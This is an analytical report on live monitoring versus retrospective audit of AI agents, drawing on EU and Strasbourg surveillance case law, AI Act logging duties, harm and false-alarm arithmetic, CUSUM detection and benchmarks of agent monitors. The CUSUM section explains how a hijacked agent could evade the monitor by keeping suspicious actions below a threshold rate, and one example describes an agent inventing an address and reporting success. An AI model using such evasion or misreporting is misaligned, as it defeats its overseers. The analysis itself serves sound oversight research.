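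The order changes when the stored data covers the whole population. Suspecting one person of terrorism is enough to justify live collection about that person, but general retention requires a threat to the nation. The American statutes are strictest about live listening, whereas the Court of Justice gave more weight to how many unsuspected people a measure covers. However, that factor can't be completely separated from timing in its ruling, because the live measure in the table applies only to suspects. The closest measure to live collection about everyone was a British scheme that had companies forward bulk data to the intelligence agencies. The Court rejected it the same day in *Privacy International*.

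The Court also held that software may scan everybody's traffic data only in the same kind of emergency that would justify storing it, even if no official sees most of the results. This differs from Kerr's view that a scan intrudes only on the people whose data it exposes to a human reader. *On the data protection requirements set out in the CJEU judgment* (2021), by the German Bundestag's Europe Section, considers whether the 2020 limits would bar permanent analysis of communications to detect offences such as child pornography. The ruling concerns laws that compel companies to act, so it does not directly settle whether a company may scan on its own initiative.

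A critic in Statewatch's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* argues that the national security exception turns the *Tele2 Sverige* principle into "a mirage", because governments can keep renewing the exception. The objection is serious. The Court said that general retention must not become systematic, but a government facing a lasting terrorist threat can make the same case at each renewal. The limit then depends on whether the reviewing body is willing to refuse.

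### IP addresses and separate storage

The 2020 ruling was more lenient about IP addresses, and a second case brought by La Quadrature du Net went further. Organisations representing copyright holders had collected the IP addresses of people suspected of sharing files illegally. A French agency, Hadopi, then asked internet companies for the names of the subscribers using them. In *Combating criminal offences and interference with fundamental rights* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that governments may, on certain conditions, require companies to retain everyone's IP addresses to combat crime in general.

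*La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, sets conditions for storing IP addresses and using them to identify suspects. Most of these conditions are meant to prevent aggregation. Companies must keep names, IP addresses, and traffic and location data in "genuinely watertight" separation so that nobody can combine them in storage. Officials may use an address only to identify a suspect, and may not trace the sites that person visits. If someone repeatedly infringes copyright, a court or independent body must approve any attempt to link their name to the titles of the works they shared, and software alone can't make that decision. An outside body must also regularly test the data-processing system's security and how reliably it detects offences, which in effect means checking its recall and false positive rate.

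La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the judgment a major U-turn that allows mass, automated access to people's identities for petty purposes. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* more cautiously describes a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. The group is right that copyright infringement is much less serious than terrorism, but the Court allowed this access only because separate storage was supposed to stop anyone from building a profile. A typical agent log would be difficult to store that way because the account name, the prompts and the contents of opened files often sit in one session record, and a reviewer needs to see them together to understand what the agent did.

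### Big Brother Watch and the stages of surveillance

The European Court of Human Rights gave its main ruling on bulk collection in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, tapped cables carrying international communications, then stored and searched some of what passed through them. The government argued that it interfered meaningfully with privacy only when it selected communications for someone to examine.

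The judges disagreed and described bulk interception as a process in four stages. An agency collects communications and initially stores them, software applies search terms, an analyst examines the results, and the agency then keeps, uses or shares what it has learned. Privacy rights apply throughout, but the interference with them grows at each stage. Collecting material and immediately discarding it is not a "particularly significant" interference. Storing it is already an interference, even in coded form that few people can read, and the need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines the contents or information about a particular person.

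The court allowed bulk interception without requiring suspicion of each person whose messages an agency collects, because agencies use it to find threats they don't yet know about. But it required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, its necessity and proportionality must be assessed at each stage, and independent supervisors must check it both during the operation and afterwards.

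The judges unanimously found a violation, citing several shortcomings in British practice. A government minister issued the warrants. Applications didn't have to state what categories of search terms GCHQ would use, and the certificates that controlled which results analysts could read were as vague as "material providing intelligence on terrorism". When analysts added a search term, such as a suspect's email address, they chose a reason from a drop-down menu and typed an explanation. The official who inspected these explanations was impressed by their quality, but the court found that this later inspection did not make up for the lack of prior approval. It held that someone else in the agency should have verified the reasons before any search that used a term tied to an identifiable person.

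The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the ruling because the Strasbourg court no longer treats access to data as a separate, further interference. Assessing the stages together is easier, but it lets strong safeguards at one stage compensate for weak ones at another. The Luxembourg court makes that harder by requiring governments to justify retention and access separately.

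### Applying the stages to an AI provider

An AI provider that looks for misuse may follow much the same sequence.

| Intelligence agency | AI provider | Safeguards the Strasbourg court required of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Collects and stores communications | Logs prompts, replies and tool calls | Independent approval of the purpose and the routes to tap |
| Applies search terms | Runs a classifier over sessions | Approval of the categories of terms; a separate check before searching for an identifiable person |
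| Has an analyst examine the results | Has an employee read flagged sessions | Clear rules on examination, detailed records and independent supervision |
| Uses or shares the findings | Closes an account or refers the user to the police | Limits on storage and sharing, independent review afterwards and a remedy for the user |

A classifier that scores every session for signs of fraud resembles a general search term, while an investigator who calls up one customer's entire history is doing something closer to searching for an email address. Following the Strasbourg reasoning, a second employee should approve the investigator's request before the history is opened. Providers could adopt this rule without changing their classifiers.

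The Convention binds states, however, so a user can't sue an AI company at the European Court of Human Rights for reading a chat. The court wanted an independent body to authorise GCHQ's operations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does apply to companies, but it doesn't require similar outside approval for a misuse classifier. A company's privacy committee is a poor substitute, since it reports to the same management that decides what to monitor. EU confidentiality rules for electronic communications bind private bodies as well as governments, but they were written for services that carry messages between people. It is doubtful that they fit a chatbot, whose provider has to process the message to answer it.

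Companies also have a weaker case for secrecy than intelligence agencies do. The Strasbourg court accepted that an agency may be unable to tell its targets about surveillance, provided that anyone who suspects it can complain to an independent body that can make binding decisions. An AI provider can usually tell a customer that it has closed an account and explain why, except when, for example, a warning would help someone destroy evidence or evade the next check. The provider also has few good reasons to deny that customer an appeal.

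An AI provider can also refuse a request or stop an agent's action, whereas GCHQ copied messages while they continued to their destination, so its four stages don't include blocking. If a provider scans a prompt, refuses it and stores nothing, the intrusion on privacy is probably fairly small under the Strasbourg court's reasoning. But the user then has no record with which to contest the refusal, and an auditor can't tell how often the classifier is wrong. The court wanted detailed records at every stage for this reason. Keeping only the decision, the rule applied and a short explanation would preserve some of that evidence without storing the whole conversation.

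A company can't avoid these privacy questions by monitoring only its agents, since their logs contain other people's details.

### Duties to keep logs and duties to delete them

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Under Article 19, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. High-risk uses include hiring, so these duties would cover an agent that screens job applicants but probably not an ordinary coding agent.

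None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that came into force six days before the first date, postponed the high-risk obligations. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight bodies.

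The same law encourages live checks for a narrower class of harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images and lack reasonable safeguards. Its preamble suggests checking prompts as the system runs, filtering outputs and using tools to detect abuse. Under the preamble, providers should also correct misuse that they observe or that others report, and those who control access to their systems could track such cases if they comply with privacy law. Live filtering and later review are both ways of meeting the ban, and legislators largely left the choice to providers.

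The GDPR's storage limitation principle, by contrast, allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. It sets no number of days. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* advises deployers to follow the longer period when another law also sets one for their logs. That advice works when the other law requires keeping a record, but not for storage limitation, which requires deletion. Article 19 of the AI Act makes its six-month minimum subject to data protection law, which suggests that the GDPR could sometimes require a shorter period.

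For most high-risk systems, the AI Act and the GDPR can probably coexist. The duty to keep logs gives a company a lawful purpose for the first six months, after which it needs a specific reason to keep anything that identifies people. The duty itself could be challenged, because the directive annulled in 2014 had the same six-month minimum and the 2020 ruling also applied the GDPR to laws that force hosting companies to retain personal data indiscriminately. But the AI Act's duty is narrower, since it covers certain systems rather than everyone's communications and is mainly meant to check how those systems work.

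How much personal data a log contains depends partly on what the company counts as an event. A hiring agent's log could show that it opened an application at 10:14, scored it and rejected it, without including the CV. Compliance Kit's *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)* recommends replacing candidates' names with codes, although, as the Baltimore flights showed, a detailed enough record can identify someone without a name. A shorter log better protects rejected applicants' privacy, but an auditor checking whether the agent was biased against some of them would also need the CVs, which the employer may have had to delete by then.

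## How delay, error rates and storage determine harm prevented and privacy lost

Whether live monitoring or retrospective audit prevents more harm depends mainly on how quickly the harm unfolds and how often each check is right.

### The arguments for acting early and for waiting

In September 2025, Partnership on AI called for automated "real-time failure detection" that can halt an agent or call in a person. Its central argument is that an agent's actions cause harm directly. A chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only if somebody acts on it, but once an agent has paid the wrong account, the money is gone. The argument applies mainly to agents that work through several steps on their own, where one early mistake can lead to others. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, tools that directly edit files, run code or make transactions rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to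 65% in February 2026.

Partnership on AI concedes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alerts or miss serious failures. The cost may be falling, since Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of live classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running the more demanding check only on the small share of traffic that a lighter one flagged. They also answer the objection that companies should confine agents rather than watch them, arguing that confinement works only against failures that someone has predicted. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to a live check that enforces a fixed list of forbidden actions.

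The case for waiting comes from the economics of law. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1983) compared rules that constrain behaviour in advance with liability, under which people pay for harm they have caused. He found that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether whoever caused the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. These conditions apply fairly well to AI oversight, although Shavell was writing about people and firms.

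Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, explains why an overseer who knows less than the person acting should tend to wait. If the authorities can't tell whether a man with a gun will threaten anyone, it may be better to punish brandishing guns than to ban carrying them. Similarly, someone who sees an agent open a payroll file may not know whether the user has a good reason for the request, but the log of the next hour would show what the agent did with the data.

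Prevention is better when penalties would not work. It is hard to catch someone who pollutes a reservoir, so Shavell suggests a fence, which is also cheaper than posting guards. Putting a police officer in every car would prevent bad driving but cost far too much. Cost is a weaker objection to monitoring by software, since a classifier can now check every AI session for a small fraction of the cost of running the session.

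Shavell (2012) later modelled another advantage of waiting. Most risky behaviour never causes harm, so a system that investigates only after harm has far fewer cases and can look at each more closely. This favours opening logs in response to complaints, provided that victims notice the harm and know whom to tell. Someone who loses money to an AI-written email, for example, probably doesn't know which company's model wrote it.

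### How delay reduces the value of a review

A simple model makes the comparison more exact. Let F be the share of the harm that happens before a reviewer can act. Let r_R be the recall of the review and r_L the recall of a live check that blocks actions immediately. If each check stops all the remaining harm in the cases it flags, then:

- review prevents r_R × (1 − F) of the harm
- blocking prevents r_L of the harm

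Suppose the review has a recall of 0.9, because the reviewer can study the whole trajectory, and the live check has a recall of 0.6. Live blocking then prevents more harm than the review if F, the share of the damage done before the review, is greater than 1 − r_L / r_R, which here is one third.

| Share of harm done before review (F) | Review alone prevents | Blocking alone prevents | Both together prevent |
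|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 96% |
| One third | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| One half | 45% | 60% | 78% |
| Nine tenths | 9% | 60% | 64% |
| All of it | 0% | 60% | 60% |

If harm builds up at a steady rate, F is the time until someone acts divided by the time the harm would otherwise last. In the alleged 103-second deletion described earlier, F would have been about 0.58 if an alert had stopped the agent after one minute. With a recall of 0.9, such alerts would save only 38% of the files on average, and a review the next morning would save none. If a hiring agent would otherwise discriminate for a year, F is one twelfth for a review after one month, which with the same recall prevents more than 80% of the harm. A live check may prevent almost none of it, because it examines each rejection separately.

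F should count only lasting harm. If a backup can restore 95% of the files an agent deleted, F is 0.05 for a review that leads to the restoration, even if the agent finished deleting them hours earlier. Good backups can therefore improve retrospective audit more than a faster reviewer would.

When an overseer uses both methods, log review can catch cases that the live check misses. Together they prevent a share of the harm equal to r_L + (1 − r_L) × r_R × (1 − F), which is 0.78 when F is one half. This formula assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to miss a case that the live check missed than any other case. That is doubtful if both checks use language models, whose errors are correlated, as *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes.

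The assumption matters little in this example. If the review missed as many as possible of the cases that the live check missed, the combined figure would fall only to 0.75. The assumption matters much more when the review is weaker. If both checks have a recall of 0.6, the formula gives 0.72, but the figure would be only 0.60 if they missed exactly the same cases. An overseer should therefore choose a reviewer that works differently from the live check, such as a person, a different model or a program that compares the agent's report with what its tools returned.

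Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together is generally best, and that regulators can set a lower standard when the threat of liability also deters harm. Similarly, a company with a reliable audit could let its live check pass more doubtful actions, as long as someone could still undo them later.

### False alarms when harm is rare

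Most of the sessions a monitor flags can be harmless, even if the monitor has high recall and a low false positive rate. Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged sessions are harmful.

In general, if π is the share of sessions that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). When π is tiny, f must also be tiny for a large share of flags to be correct. For half of the flags to be correct in this example, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 11,000.

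With the same 1,000 errors, a live monitor that blocks what it flags interrupts 1,000 legitimate tasks, while an audit in which employees read every flagged session exposes 1,000 private transcripts of people who did nothing wrong. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which describes a detector for unauthorised agents on company computers, estimates that a false positive takes up a few minutes of a security analyst's time. It warns that a detector that interrupts programmers every time they build their software will lose their trust within a day.

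That comparison leaves out the users whose transcripts analysts read. Reviewing all 1,090 flags at five minutes each would take about 91 hours of staff time, which a large company can easily afford. The users lose privacy, usually without ever learning of it. When live monitoring interrupts people's work, they notice, and they complain or leave. A company therefore has a stronger commercial reason to reduce false alarms in live monitoring than in audits.

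Published tests can understate the problem of false alerts because they include far more attacks than a real system would meet. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They calculated that in an audit where only 2% of sessions contained a successful attack, one detector that ranked sessions fairly well would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 250.

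False alarms also affect some users more than others. The same detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to be difficult to classify. If this holds outside the test, people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as security researchers, will have their tasks blocked or their transcripts read more often than other users.

A second automatic check can spare many harmless sessions from human review. If a slower model re-examines the 1,090 flagged sessions and keeps 95% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 86 harmful sessions and 50 harmless ones remain. An audit can run this check overnight, before anyone reads a transcript, whereas a live system has to run it while the user waits.

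### Errors over many steps

The example so far assumes the monitor makes one decision per session, but a live check on an agent usually makes one at every step. If the false positive rate is f per step and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At 0.1% per step, that is about 18% over 200 steps. In a million harmless sessions of 200 steps, the monitor would interrupt about 180,000, compared with 1,000 if it made one decision per session. To get back to 1,000, it could raise only one false alarm in about 200,000 steps.

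Anthropic's figure of 0.4% for Claude Code's classifier looks less reassuring on this basis, because the developer would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block over the thirteen calls the classifier would examine in the example session. In practice the errors probably cluster, because a classifier that misjudges something unusual about a project may do so repeatedly. False alarms would then affect fewer developers, but each of them several times.

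Judging a session after it ends doesn't automatically avoid this problem. AlignmentCheck, one of the monitors that Abbasi and colleagues tested, flags a whole session if any step looks wrong. The reviewing software has to assess the steps together to keep errors from accumulating.

The chance of catching real harm also grows with the number of harmful steps. A monitor that catches 30% of harmful steps has an 83% chance of catching at least one in a five-step attack, again assuming independence. This helps against a long theft of data but much less against an attack in which the first harmful step does most of the damage.

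### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

A live monitor can also combine weak signals instead of treating each step separately. The best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at zero. After each observation, it updates the score as follows:

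new score = max(0, old score + log(p₁ / p₀))

Here p₀ is the probability of that observation under normal behaviour and p₁ is its probability after the change the monitor is designed to detect. Suspicious observations raise the score and ordinary ones lower it, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose an agent normally opens a file unrelated to its task in 1% of its steps, but a hijacked agent does so in 10%. Each unrelated file adds log(0.10 / 0.01), or about 2.3, to the score, and each ordinary step subtracts about 0.1. If the alarm threshold is 5, a single unrelated file is not enough to trigger an alarm, and its effect fades after about 25 ordinary steps. Three unrelated files trigger an alarm if there are no more than 20 ordinary steps in total between the first and the last.

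A monitor that flagged every unrelated file would raise a false alarm in 87% of harmless 200-step sessions, compared with only about 4% for CUSUM. But CUSUM would take roughly 35 steps on average to detect a hijacking, and a hijacked agent can do a great deal in that time.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with an average that shifts at the 500th observation by too little to see on a graph. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but would also have produced a false alarm at observation 112.

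The delay grows slowly as the overseer demands fewer false alarms. When the permitted false alarm rate α is low, the average delay is about |log α| / D, where D measures how sharply the new behaviour differs from the old. In the example of the hijacked agent, D is about 0.14, so cutting the false alarm rate tenfold adds about 16 steps to the average delay. If observations are independent and both the normal and changed behaviour are known exactly, a slight variant of CUSUM provably has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for any given false alarm rate.

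Agents meet neither assumption very well. Each step depends on earlier ones, and *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Yao Xie, 2026), which recommends sequential alarms for deployed models, argues that the statistics must account for this dependence. Normal behaviour also differs between systems. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) calibrated a CUSUM monitor on one model and applied it to another, where it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. It worked much better after recalibration on the new model.

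An intruder can also exploit the method's assumptions. In the example, a hijacked agent could open unrelated files at up to four times the normal rate and still lower the score on average, as long as it did so in fewer than about 4% of its steps. It would then trigger an alarm only if it happened to open several of these files close together. *Many Steps into One* cites earlier work showing that, when the assumed change is wrong, the delay can exceed the usual time between false alarms.

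Many failures are too quick for evidence to accumulate. Dubey found that the CUSUM monitor had a large advantage over a method without memory only when the agent took nine or more steps after the failure began. In an outside set of 771 failed runs, only 7% lasted that long, and 61% ended within three steps. CUSUM suits slow problems, such as an agent drifting from its task, rather than a deletion that takes a single step.

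Like log review, live detection of slow harm requires storage. Within a session, CUSUM needs only one number and a description of normal behaviour. But to catch a user who spreads a fraud over six months of separate conversations, the provider has to carry a score from each conversation to the next and link it to an account.

A score is less intrusive to keep than transcripts, but it amounts to a suspicion rating for every customer, and neither the customer nor an auditor can check how it arose without the underlying records. The provider also has to decide in advance what to count. If investigators discover a new type of fraud in June, they can search stored transcripts for it back to January, but they can't do this with a score built for something else. Justice Kagan was troubled in *Chatrie* by the same ability to ask new questions about old records that makes transcripts useful to investigators.

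### Deterring users and correcting agents

Reviews can also prevent harm by discouraging people from attempting it. An article on law enforcement from FindLaw, a legal reference site, gives the basic arithmetic. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, a $4,000 fine makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. A review long after the act can still deter people, as long as they know about it and believe that the penalty will follow.

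The earlier model can include deterrence. If the prospect of an audit deters a share d of the harm, review prevents d + (1 − d) × r_R × (1 − F). With F at one half, review prevents 45% of the harm without deterrence and 61.5% if it also deters 30%, slightly more than the 60% that blocking prevents. Blocking may also deter people, but a user who faces no penalty for a refused request can reword it and try again.

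Deterrence works only on people whom the overseer can identify and who have something to lose. In Shavell's model of liability, a person's incentive to take care depends on q × min(h, y), where q is the chance of being sued, h is the harm and y is what the person owns. Someone who could do $1 million of harm, owns $20,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of being sued faces an expected loss of $2,000. An anonymous user who can replace a closed account in minutes has almost nothing to lose. Audits are therefore better suited to employees and verified business customers, while blocking is more important for anonymous users.

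Logs also allow an overseer to penalise attempts that did no harm. Shavell describes an act that benefits the culprit by 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only if the harm occurs won't deter someone with assets below 500, because a 10% chance of losing them is an expected loss of less than 50. A penalty that is certain to follow the act itself can deter anyone with at least 50. A provider that suspends accounts for attempted fraud applies the same principle, although it has to be more confident about what the user intended, since there is no victim to confirm it.

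An overseer can only correct, restrict or withdraw an AI agent, because the agent has no money or liberty to lose. Any threat of punishment has to be directed at the people and companies responsible for it. But correction has an advantage over punishment, because a fix can protect every later session that uses the same system.

Suppose a fault causes an agent to delete live files in 100 of a million sessions a day. A review the next day comes too late to help the first victims, so F is 1 for each of them. But if the fault would otherwise last 30 days and engineers fix it after two, only about 7% of the deletions it would have caused happen before the fix.

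Software can find such a fault without scanning every session. If it examines a random 1% of sessions with a recall of 90%, it has about a 60% chance of catching at least one of the 100 deletions on the first day, and a 93% chance within three days. Sampling is much less useful against an individual who misuses the system once, because that session has only a 1% chance of being sampled. A company that reviews logs to find its agents' faults can therefore read far less than one looking for individual wrongdoers.

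### Privacy as a stock and a flow

Monitoring affects privacy through both the number of conversations scanned by software or read by people each day and the number kept in storage. Investigators can search stored conversations, outsiders can steal them and courts can demand them. If daily volume is steady, the number in storage equals the number of new conversations a day multiplied by the retention period in days. A provider that handles ten million conversations a day holds 300 million with a retention period of 30 days and 7.3 billion with one of two years.

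The table shows what would happen if that provider used the monitor from the base-rate example. It assumes that live and retrospective checks have the same error rates and that, except in the first row, employees read every flagged conversation.

| Arrangement | Scanned each day | Read by employees each day | In storage after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live blocking, with nothing kept | 10 million | None | None |
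| Live check, with flagged conversations kept for two years | 10 million | About 10,900 | About 8 million |
| Audit of a 1% sample, with everything kept for 30 days | 100,000 | About 109 | 300 million |
| Audit of everything, with 30-day retention | 10 million | About 10,900 | 300 million |
| Audit of everything, with two-year retention | 10 million | About 10,900 | 7.3 billion |

Live blocking without storage retains the fewest conversations, but software still examines every conversation. If the provider kept only flagged conversations, about eleven in twelve of the 8 million would be harmless. Sampling greatly reduces the number of conversations examined but not the number stored, because the provider still keeps those it doesn't examine.

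Longer retention increases what a single failure can expose. If there is a 1% chance each year that thieves copy the whole store, the expected number of conversations stolen is 3 million a year with 30-day retention and 73 million with two-year retention. The extra 7 billion stored conversations help investigators only with cases that come to light after the first month or that need older evidence. A provider considering longer retention should find out how many such cases it has.

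Privacy loss can also grow faster than the number of stored conversations, because an investigator can compare any conversation with any other. Someone who has two conversations a day leaves 60 in a 30-day store and 1,460 in a two-year store, about 24 times as many. The number of possible pairs rises from 1,770 to about 1.07 million, a factor of about 600. Most pairs reveal nothing, so the number of pairs is only a crude measure, but it shows why a long record of one person can be much more revealing than the same number of conversations from strangers.

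Agent sessions are harder to count this way because one session may contain thousands of other people's records. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding how closely to monitor an agent, and how much detail to log, according to the risk of its work. An agent that summarises meetings needs less of both than one that checks loan applications. The same principle could determine how long to keep logs. A bank might keep a record of each payment for years but wait only a few weeks, until it had dealt with any complaints, before deleting the text of the customer files its agent had opened.

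## Controlled tests of monitors that see part or all of a record

The formulas for harm prevented use the recall of both a live check and a later review. Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure how much the two recalls differ. A live monitor has to judge the steps taken so far (a prefix), while a reviewer has the finished record.

The missing steps matter because they can change the meaning of earlier ones. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) defines the key failure in a run as the first critical error that the agent never corrects. Nobody can apply that definition while the agent is still working, because the agent may still correct the error.

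### Cutting the record at the first risky step

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, came closest to measuring the loss directly. They asked language models to audit 536 synthetic runs, 400 of which contained a dangerous mistake that the agent had made without any attacker's influence. In one, the agent failed to look up a hotel's address, reported success and invented the address. The researchers then cut off each risky run just after its first risky step and mixed these prefixes with 400 prefixes from safe runs.

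Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on finished records, scored 80 out of 100 on them and 64 on prefixes. The scores aren't fully comparable, because three-quarters of the finished records were risky, compared with half of the prefixes. However, the published results are detailed enough to work out the underlying counts.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Risky records flagged | Safe records flagged |
|---|---|---|
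| Finished records | 350 of 400 (88%) | 33 of 136 (24%) |
| Prefixes | 161 of 400 (40%) | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |

Sonnet was thus less accurate and less likely to raise an alarm on prefixes than on finished records. Averaging its accuracy on risky and safe records removes the effect of the different mix and gives 82% for finished records and 67% for prefixes. The mix has a large effect on weaker models' scores. Qwen3-8B's published score rose from 51 to 59 on prefixes, although it flagged a slightly smaller share of the risky records and a larger share of the safe ones.

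Some of Sonnet's loss comes from having fewer chances to notice something, rather than from a lack of hindsight. The risky runs contain more than two risky steps on average, and an auditor with the finished record can catch any of them. Even two independent chances at 40% would give a recall of 64%. A live monitor would also get the later chances, but only after the first risky step had taken effect.

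If the two recall figures held in practice, blocking at the first risky step would prevent more harm than a later review only if more than half of the harm happened before the review, compared with one-third in the earlier example. This estimate is rough because Sonnet also raised far fewer false alarms on prefixes, and a more sensitive setting would have caught more.

Models that saw the whole record were still not good at explaining what went wrong. Sonnet scored 46 and trained people scored 82 at finding the risky steps in finished records and naming the broad type of mistake. The real gap may be larger or smaller, because Wang and colleagues kept only runs that three annotators had all accepted, which removed the doubtful cases.

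### AgentForesight

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a model to judge unfinished runs of systems in which several agents share a job, such as one that writes code and another that tests it. After every step, the model sees the record so far and must either let the run continue or raise an alarm. An alarm must name the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the earliest step where a correction would have turned failure into success.

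The researchers collected 2,272 runs on coding problems, mathematics and open-ended research questions. Of these, 1,158 succeeded and 1,114 failed. In at least 580 of the failures, the researchers planted the error by corrupting a step in a successful run. For naturally occurring failures, they used a language model to propose where the run had gone wrong and required at least two of three further checks to agree.

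They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two stages:

- The model first learned from pairs of prefixes that differed by one step. The correct answer was "continue" just before the decisive error and "alarm" just after it.
- Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the right step and agent. The reward for the step was exp(−(guess − truth)² / 2σ²), which is 1 for an exact answer and shrinks as the guess moves further away. The constant σ sets how quickly it shrinks.

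The main measure, Exact-F1, combines the share of failed runs in which the auditor identifies the exact step that went wrong with the share of its alarms that identify the correct step. The untrained model scored 21. One stage alone raised the score to 36, the other alone raised it to 50, and both together raised it to 66. The table compares the model trained with both stages to general-purpose models on 332 runs held back for testing.

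| Auditor | Exact-F1 | Failed runs with the exact step named | Successful runs flagged | Seconds per check | Charge per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 66.4 | 59.5% | 2.4% | 1.0 | None (own hardware) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.6 | 54.0% | 43.2% | 25.8 | $2.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.7 | 47.2% | 59.8% | 10.6 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7 | 38.0% | 67.9% | 12.1 | $0.92 |
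| GPT-4.1 | 27.4 | 38.0% | 85.8% | 3.6 | $3.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5 | 33.1% | 68.6% | 1.3 | $1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 21.1 | 36.2% | 46.2% | 2.3 | None (own hardware) |

AgentForesight outperformed DeepSeek-V4-Pro mostly by raising fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged 4 of the 169 successful runs, while DeepSeek flagged 73 (43%). The two were closer on the 163 failed runs, where AgentForesight named the exact step in 97 and DeepSeek in 88. If alarms that named the wrong step are also counted, AgentForesight caught 77% of the failures, and DeepSeek's scores imply that it caught about 87%.

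One of the four false alarms shows why prefixes are hard to judge. An agent checking a sum wrote that the answer was wrong, then recalculated it at the next step and found that it was right. A reader of the full record would have seen the correction.

The researchers also discarded any successful run that contained a failed tool call. Real agents often hit an error and recover, so the false positive rate would probably be higher in actual use.

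Planted errors may also have inflated the results. AgentForesight beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about 30 points on coding, where every error was planted, but by only 7 on the research questions, where most errors were natural. A model trained on planted errors may partly learn to recognize signs of planting. AgentForesight still beat GPT-4.1 on an outside set of failed runs, identifying the right step 58% of the time against 38%, but that set contained no successful runs on which to count false alarms.

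The study doesn't show how much accuracy the auditor lost by judging steps before the run had finished. AgentDebug, the only method in the study that read finished records, scored 9.6, lower than the same untrained model judging step by step. But AgentDebug's prompt was written for runs already known to have failed, and the researchers had not trained it on their data. A fair comparison would train the same model on finished records and test it on the same runs.

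The average run has 11.5 steps, so an agent that waited for DeepSeek-V4-Pro after each step would lose about five minutes per run, compared with 12 seconds for AgentForesight. DeepSeek would cost about three cents a run. A review after the run could use a single call instead of one per step.

### How much of the past a monitor needs

A live monitor can use only the record so far, and its designers choose how much of that record to show it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests the effect of this choice on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The same model judged the agent's actions either from the current message alone or from the whole conversation so far, with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

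| Type of misuse | Recall from the current message | Recall from the conversation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful task split into small requests | 78% | 94% |
| Instructions planted by an outsider | 82% | 99.7% |

Earlier context clearly helped, but only when the monitor was set up to judge the right thing. A version that read every message and judged the intent behind the requested tasks did well on split tasks but hardly better than chance on planted instructions, where the user's requests were innocent and only the agent's actions revealed the problem.

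A 10% false positive rate is also far too high for ordinary traffic. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example, this monitor would raise about a thousand false flags for every true one. Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate would be a better measure of whether a provider could use the monitor.

Some misuse is spread over separate sessions, each with its own record. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, using the same model for all of them:

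- One judged each session separately. It had a recall of 45%.
- One picked the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and judged them together. Its recall was 72%.
- Magnet, the detector they propose, noted which components of a known type of attack each session had produced, such as a fake login form or an email template, and added them up for each user. Its recall was 75%.

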